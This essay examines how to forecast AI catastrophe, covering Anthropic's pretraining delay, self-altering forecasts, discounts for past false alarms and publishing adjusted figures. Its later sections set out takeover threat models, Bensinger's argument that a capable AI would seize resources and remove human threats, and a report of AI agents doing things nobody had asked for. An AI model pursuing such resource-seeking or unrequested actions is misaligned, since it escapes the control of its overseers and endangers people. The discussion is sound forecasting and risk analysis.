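Acting in time does not necessarily reduce the risk, as Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining (the long first stage of training) shows.

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called the company's training delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The AI Futures Project estimated the effect with a model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay.

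The same group of forecasters, and others using its model, have estimated the effect of stronger measures. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, 2026). Companies would lose little during the wait because they could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Larsen and Dean propose moving computing power away from research that makes models more capable (*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, 2026). They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by about a year.

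The timing model can convert these delays into a chance of acting in time. The table assumes 12 months of warning and a mean response time of 24 months, and adds each full delay to the warning.

| Measure | Modelled delay | Chance that a further response comes in time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 39.3% |
| Six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days | 39.6% |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days | 42% |
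| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days | 49% |
| 15% cap on computing power | About a year | 63% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the delays are to different milestones. The estimates also come from one family of models, and several of the people using those models want a much stronger slowdown than Amodei does, which might make them quick to find his proposals inadequate. Lifland stresses that the estimates for waiting periods are medians of very wide ranges.

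A more important reservation is that the estimate of two to three days counts only delay, which is just one way to reduce risk. If Anthropic uses the time to improve security and alignment, as it intends, the model will be safer even if it arrives no later than it otherwise would have.

The delay may also have changed very little. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and be about to spend the time on later stages of their training, as it would have anyway. Another replied that a sham pause would be a serious scandal and that an employee would probably expose it.

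Before using the lower of two conditional forecasts, a forecaster has to judge whether the company did what the people who gave that forecast had in mind, not just whether it acted.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

People may respond to a forecast as well as to the danger it describes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that people's choices change the odds of an AI disaster, and so rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. If a published forecast changes those choices, it also changes the probability it was meant to describe.

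In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked whether a public forecast can be right if people react to it. If an official announces that the price of a crop will be high, farmers plant more of it and the price falls. The same year, Herbert Simon asked the same question about election forecasts in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, since some voters move to the expected winner and others to the expected loser.

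Both papers concluded that a correct public forecast can exist, provided that the outcome changes smoothly with the published number. When the forecast is a probability, the resulting risk can't be lower than a published 0% or higher than a published 100%. Because the risk changes smoothly as the published number rises from 0% to 100%, the two must be equal at some point.

Suppose the risk of a disaster is 40% if nobody acts, and that action removes a share of the risk equal to twice the published forecast. If *f* is the published forecast, the resulting risk is

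0.4 × (1 − 2*f*)

| Published forecast | Share of the risk removed | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 8% |
| 22% | 44% | 22% |
| 8% | 16% | 34% |

Suppose a catastrophe has a 40% chance of happening if nobody responds to a forecast, and publishing a forecast of *f* lowers that chance to 0.4 − 0.8*f*. If a forecaster publishes 40%, people are frightened into reducing the risk to 8%, a fifth of what she forecast. If she foresees this and publishes 8% instead, people do less and the risk is 34%. The only forecast that matches the resulting risk is about 22.2%, the solution of *f* = 0.4 − 0.8*f*.

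Yet the risk is almost three times as high after the accurate forecast as after the inaccurate 40% one. In this example, publishing 50% would eliminate the risk, although nobody had reason to believe the risk was that high. A forecaster who cares more about preventing the disaster than about her record therefore has a motive to exaggerate, at least until people notice and stop listening.

Publishing the 40% as a warning would be honest, but it wouldn't fully solve the problem. If people react to the warning, the risk falls to 8%, but if she then reports this, they may relax again.

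In machine learning, this problem is called *performative prediction*, after a 2020 paper of that title by Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower will default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper shows that a model repeatedly retrained on data its own predictions have influenced will stabilize under certain conditions, one of which is that people don't react too strongly to the predictions.

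In the example, if the forecaster keeps publishing the risk that resulted from her last forecast, her forecasts go 40%, 8%, 34%, 13%, 30%, and slowly approach 22%. But suppose people react more strongly, and action removes a share of the risk equal to three times the published forecast, up to all of it. Then her forecasts alternate between 40% and 0% forever, even though a forecast of 18% would have been right.

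Both multipliers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured a real one for a catastrophe. The effect is probably close to zero for most forecasts. A survey median that only specialists read will hardly change what governments do, so forecasters can ignore the problem in that case.

The effect could be large if the reader can act alone. Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". A forecast that convinced him would then change the risk abruptly rather than smoothly, which breaks the condition that Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon relied on. Suppose a company will stop if it reads a forecast of 25% or more, and that the risk is 40% if it continues and 5% if it stops. A forecast of 25% or more then makes the risk 5%, and a lower forecast leaves it at 40%, so no single number can be right. The forecaster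 can still publish both the risk if the company continues and the risk if it stops.

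## Deciding how far to adjust a forecast of AI catastrophe

A forecast of AI catastrophe can allow for the expected response and still be too gloomy for other reasons. Many people would lower such forecasts further because earlier alarms about technology came to nothing. Their argument has four steps:

1. Most past alarms about technology were false.
2. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are the same kind of alarm.
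3. AI forecasters share the bias that made the earlier alarms too gloomy.
4. Readers should therefore lower the probabilities that AI forecasters give.

*The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), an essay in Palladium magazine, opens by listing nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as threats that were each supposed to destroy civilisation, and adds that many people now fear AI.

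### The record of past alarms

Some critics cite just one failed alarm. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, as *The doomers were right* recalls, compared fears about AI to fears about coffee. Rulers once worried that coffee houses would breed revolution. In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander objected that such an example proves only that some alarms are false, which nobody doubts. It is just as easy to name dangers that people took too lightly, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. A general rule would require evidence that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander doubted that anyone had such evidence or could get it. (Coffee is a poor example anyway, since coffee-house politics contributed to revolutions in England and France.)

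Alexander noticed that people on his own side, who worry about AI, sometimes argue the same way. They cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford's mistake doesn't show that superintelligence is possible, just as mistaken fears about coffee don't show that AI is safe.

In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Safety*, Malcolm and Simone Collins reply that accurate and inaccurate predictions of doom follow different patterns, and that fears about AI may be misplaced. They consider, for example, whether an alarm comes with a practical remedy. Sorting cases by their features is better than citing a single example, but anyone who finds a pattern in cases with known outcomes still has to test it on others. The lack of a practical remedy is also a strange reason for comfort, because it would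 make a real danger worse.

Forecasts of nuclear proliferation provide the best support for the claim that most warnings of catastrophe prove wrong. Most of these forecasts overestimated proliferation over ten and twenty years. But researchers have scored few forecasts of catastrophe on any other subject.

The size of the adjustment also depends heavily on which past alarms count as failures. *The doomers were right* disputes the idea that past alarms were mostly false. One alarm it mentions is that machines would put textile workers out of work. Many hand weavers did lose their work to machines, although society as a whole grew richer. Other alarms can't yet be called false, because nuclear war and severe global warming are both still possible. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast wrong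 before 2043.

### Which past cases AI resembles

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also reviewed the election deepfakes, put AI in the same category as electricity and the internet. They accept that AI may transform society, but object to treating it as a kind of separate species that could become superintelligent.

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risk from advanced AI, thinks such AI is unlike any earlier tool. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), he argues that an AI able to do all the sciences would probably surpass people at them immediately or very soon afterwards, which would make the history of electricity a poor guide to AI.

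Even if AI does belong with ordinary technologies, past alarms about them were mostly about harms short of human extinction. Victorian doctors feared that the jolting of trains drove some passengers mad. New Yorkers in the 1880s feared overhead electric wires, which did kill people. Some people did expect the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, to destroy the Earth, but physicists overwhelmingly disagreed, whereas experts on AI are divided about its dangers. Few other technologies have led so many of their own specialists to warn of a global catastrophe. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example, and people still disagree about how much of the world's survival since 1945 was luck.

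*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* shows how hard it is to settle which cases to use. The economist Robin Hanson estimates the danger from historical trends, but his critic sees no reason to be more than 90% sure that AI will develop at a survivable pace. Hanson replied that the critic had appealed only to uncertainty and offered no other basis for an estimate. That complaint is fair, but Hanson's choice of trends is also a judgement, and he can't tell from those trends whether AI will follow them.

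Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that extinction caused by AI has no usable reference class. They quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever left, but Tetlock could compare it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Kapoor and Narayanan say none of these gives any information about the chance of losing control of a superintelligent AI.

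If they are right, the second step of the argument for a discount fails, because a forecast that belongs to no group can't be discounted for a group's false alarms. The two groups with the best-documented records also suggest opposite adjustments. An AI takeover would be an accident in a new kind of system, and official estimates of accidents in reactors and the Space Shuttle were too low. But many of the people forecasting a takeover are specialists warning about their own subject, and weapons specialists' forecasts were mostly too high.

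### Whether AI forecasters share the bias

Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that forecasts of extinction from AI are too high for reasons unrelated to reference classes. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce that belief. Among people who work on AI safety, giving a high estimate can be a way to show commitment. Some forecasters are also effective altruists, who were already worried about AI, and there is little new evidence that could change anyone's mind. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has measured how much these factors raise the estimates.

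They also argue that people couldn't detect the bias from a record of past forecasts. Suppose one forecaster always states the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. Each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, or about a trillion under the Brier score, for the first to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

Comparing total scores makes the problem look harder than it is, because the two forecasters agree about 99% of the time. A researcher could instead look only at the occasions when the second forecaster said 1%. In Kapoor and Narayanan's example, those events would happen about half as often as forecast. Roughly 3,000 such forecasts would be enough to show this, but nobody has that many resolved forecasts of catastrophe.

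Kapoor and Narayanan concede in a footnote to the essay that forecasters may also underestimate the risk. They set this aside because they think people who want governments to restrict AI should have to justify their numbers. That is a reasonable view of the burden of proof, but it doesn't show whether the forecasts are too high or too low. A reader of the essay made much the same point by asking whether uncertainty could make forecasts too low as well as too high.

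*Overconfident Pessimism* describes an error in the other direction. Scientists who agree that the future is very hard to predict will then say confidently that some difficult technology is more than 50 years away. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for 50 years, and two years later they both flew. The essay recommends that people who know little about a technology widen their range of dates at both ends. Wright's mistake is a single memorable anecdote, so it is weak evidence. The tournament on existential risk is better evidence, because experts and superforecasters both gave low probabilities to AI test results that then came about.

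Sleepwalk bias differs from these errors because it concerns society's response to the danger. Stefan Schubert saw signs of it in Bensinger's essay, which gives ten reasons for expecting ruin. Nine are about AI and how people build it, and only one is about society's response. Schubert thought the list worked better as a case for taking the danger seriously than as a prediction of ruin, since a prediction has to account for that response in detail.

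### What a stronger response would change

Bensinger answered that his forecast depends mostly on how hard it is to align an AI, meaning to make it pursue the goals its makers intend, and not on people failing to notice the danger. In his essay, he argues roughly that almost any plan for achieving a very difficult goal works better if it includes gathering resources and removing threats, and that humans are a possible threat and need resources an AI could use for something else. He says current training methods produce systems that behave as intended in familiar situations, but superhuman scientific work would put them in unfamiliar ones, and nobody can look inside them to check what they are aiming at. He adds that new, complex software usually fails in ways its makers didn't foresee.

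Only one of Bensinger's reasons was about society. He wrote that neither AI researchers nor the wider world took the danger seriously "as of April 2023", and added that this could change. But he thought that even a public panic followed by bans might gain only five years, or at best 20, and that the alignment problem would still be there afterwards.

The table shows why he and Schubert can agree about the response and still disagree about the forecast. The numbers are invented.

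| Effect of the response | Risk with it | Risk without it | Forecast if it is 20% likely | Forecast if it is 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly solves the problem | 5% | 60% | 49% | 16% |
| Mostly delays the problem | 80% | 90% | 88% | 82% |

Underestimating the chance of a response causes a large error in the forecast if the response would mostly solve the problem, but matters little if it would only delay the problem. In the second case, correcting for sleepwalk bias lowers the forecast by only six points.

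Schubert also asked how anyone could be unsure how society will respond yet fairly sure of doom. Bensinger agreed that these views were in tension, and said that this uncertainty was one of his main reasons for hope. So they mainly disagree about how much a realistic response could achieve, which the history of other technologies can't settle.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, doubts that people will ever agree it is time to act on dangerous AI. *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) starts from a 1968 experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks this is because people are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire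 than smoke is, but it gets people out of the building because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He argued that every sign of dangerous AI would be open to dispute, so none would serve as an alarm.

If he is right, institutions will have no warning time in which to respond. But they can act before everyone agrees, as the European Union did when it proposed its AI law in 2021.

Yudkowsky overestimated people's fear of looking foolish. Heads of AI companies now call publicly for a slowdown, and Barnett could already point to considerable public concern in 2023. Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about governments. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes them as mostly "debating, drafting and waiting" while OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers investigated tens of thousands of episodes in which AI agents did things nobody had asked for. OpenAI had paused training for the second time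 since July.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. If they are right, there will be more time to respond than the speed of AI progress suggests. However, the organisations that are slow to adopt AI include those that would have to regulate it and build defences against it. Kapoor and colleagues accept that institutions need serious reform, and call resilience (society's ability to withstand harm and recover) the most neglected defence. Their argument is stronger for harms that spread through the economy than for an AI that escapes from a laboratory, because slow adoption by companies wouldn't delay the escaped AI.

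Paul Christiano puts less trust in the institutional response. Wells reports that he opened his lectures in Toronto by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Gibbs (2026) reports in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* that he told the same audience that recent events were roughly what he would expect to see shortly before something very bad. In September he had written that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Christiano has clearly considered the response and found it inadequate, so it would be a mistake to lower his forecast on the grounds that he overlooked it, though he may have misjudged it.

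Christiano has also given a separate figure for the technology. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that he sees a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. He put the chance of a takeover in that year at about 10%. If a takeover requires such an AI, he must think that one would lead to a takeover at least 30% of the time, because 10% is 30% of one third. (A slowdown would make the AI less likely and so push the 30% up.)

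### Adjusting a forecast of 10%

Even if AI forecasts are too pessimistic, readers don't have to respond by lowering them. Kapoor and Narayanan would keep the forecasts out of policy and choose measures that help even if the risk is negligible. One of their readers asked whether the measures shouldn't also help if the risk is high. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, an employee of the forecasting website Metaculus replies in defence of the forecasts, partly because they let others check which forecasters have been accurate. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. But a government that rejects an expensive measure has still judged, at least implicitly, that the risk is too low to justify the cost. It seems better to state that judgement as a number that others can criticise.

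Suppose a reader starts from a 10% forecast that already accounts for everything, including the institutional response. She thinks each of the first three steps in the argument for a discount is 80% likely to be right if the steps before it are. The chance that all three are right is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about one half.

She also has to decide how large the bias is if it exists. It is convenient to express it in odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Odds never produce an impossible answer, whereas tripling a probability of 40% would give 120%. If forecasters overstate the odds threefold, the true odds are 1 to 27, or 3.6%. With an even chance of no bias or of this bias, her adjusted forecast is

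0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 3.6% = 6.8%

This assumes that if the argument for a discount fails, the forecast is unbiased. It could instead be too low, as the calculated risks of reactors were. If the odds are understated threefold, the true odds are 3 to 9, or 25%. Now suppose she gives a one-half chance to no bias, a quarter to threefold overstatement and a quarter to threefold understatement:

0.5 × 10% + 0.25 × 3.6% + 0.25 × 25% = 12.1%

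She is as unsure about the direction of the bias as she is about whether it exists, yet her estimate has gone up. This is because correcting a threefold overstatement subtracts 6.4 percentage points, while correcting a threefold understatement adds 15. The correction would lower her forecast only if she thought overstatement was more than 2.3 times as likely as understatement.

| Original forecast | Even chance of no bias or overstatement | Half no bias, a quarter each way |
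|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 6.8% | 12.1% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 50% |
| 90% | 82.5% | 87.9% |

Uncertainty about the direction of the bias pulls every forecast towards 50%, raising low forecasts and lowering high ones. It therefore doesn't support a 90% forecast of catastrophe.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates argues that averaging the possibilities is misleading when estimates of a risk differ by orders of magnitude. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%, the average is 3.7%, even though the risk is probably 1% or less. In a discussion of the piece, Bates preferred the geometric mean of the odds as a default but accepted that there was a reasonable case for a simple average. A geometric mean multiplies the values together and takes a root, which gives extreme values less influence. Using it would change the reader's 6.8% to 6.0% and her 12.1% back to 10%.

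The rules of probability require the simple average here, because only one of the reader's possibilities can be true and she has given each a probability. If she faced many independent dangers like the one in Bates's case, about 3.7% of them would end in catastrophe. The geometric mean can be a good way to combine the opinions of several people, but she is combining her own possibilities.

The factor of three is invented, and no record of past forecasts is good enough to replace it with a measured one. It is also small compared with the disagreement among experts. In the tournament on existential risk, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less, according to Kapoor and Narayanan. These figures differ by a factor of 48, so the choice of starting forecast can matter far more than the correction.

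A single correction can also hide two errors that partly cancel. A simplified version of Christiano's forecast combines a one-in-three chance of superintelligence with a 30% chance that it leads to a takeover, for a total of 10%. Someone who thinks forecasters underestimate AI progress might triple the odds of superintelligence, raising its chance to 60%. If she also thinks they exaggerate how readily capable AI causes harm, she might divide the odds of a takeover by three, lowering that chance to 12.5%. Her forecast is then 0.6 × 12.5%, or 7.5%. That is close to the 6.8% from the simple discount, but in her forecast superintelligence is more likely than not to arrive, and there is less time to prepare.

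### Publishing an adjusted figure

Anyone who publishes an adjusted forecast should publish the original next to it. Otherwise the next person may apply the same discount again. If an analyst, a minister's adviser and a journalist each apply in turn the discount that turned 10% into 6.8%, without knowing about the others, the public will read 3.1%.

The forecast should also state what response it assumes. According to Wells, Christiano's three-year figure of about 50% assumes that AI development continues as rapidly as possible. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) instead gives the condition as AI labs failing to take proactive steps. Anthropic's six-week delay is arguably a proactive step, but the industry as a whole may still be moving about as fast as it can, so a reader with only these two reports can't tell whether the 50% still applies.

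A discount that assumes people will respond to a risk should not weaken that response. Suppose the risk is 5% with a set of safety measures and 20% without them, and the measures are two-thirds likely. The forecast is then 10%. If an adviser lowers this to 6.8% and legislators conclude that the measures are unnecessary, the chance of the measures might fall to one third, and the risk would rise to 15%. A reader of Kapoor and Narayanan's essay gave the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. The forecast of an impact is lower because people would probably try to deflect the asteroid, but it would be absurd to cancel the attempt because of the low forecast. Legislators therefore need the forecasts with and without the measures, 5% and 20%, as well as the overall 10%. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that officials can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a particular action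 would change the risk.

Finally, anyone who adjusts the forecast should say in advance what would make them reverse the adjustment. Someone who lowers it because governments usually respond could promise to restore the original forecast if an AI system kills people and no major government passes a binding rule within a year. Someone who raises it because AI has progressed faster than expected could promise to do the same if progress falls behind published forecasts for a year. A year without a takeover would be only weak evidence that 10% was too high.
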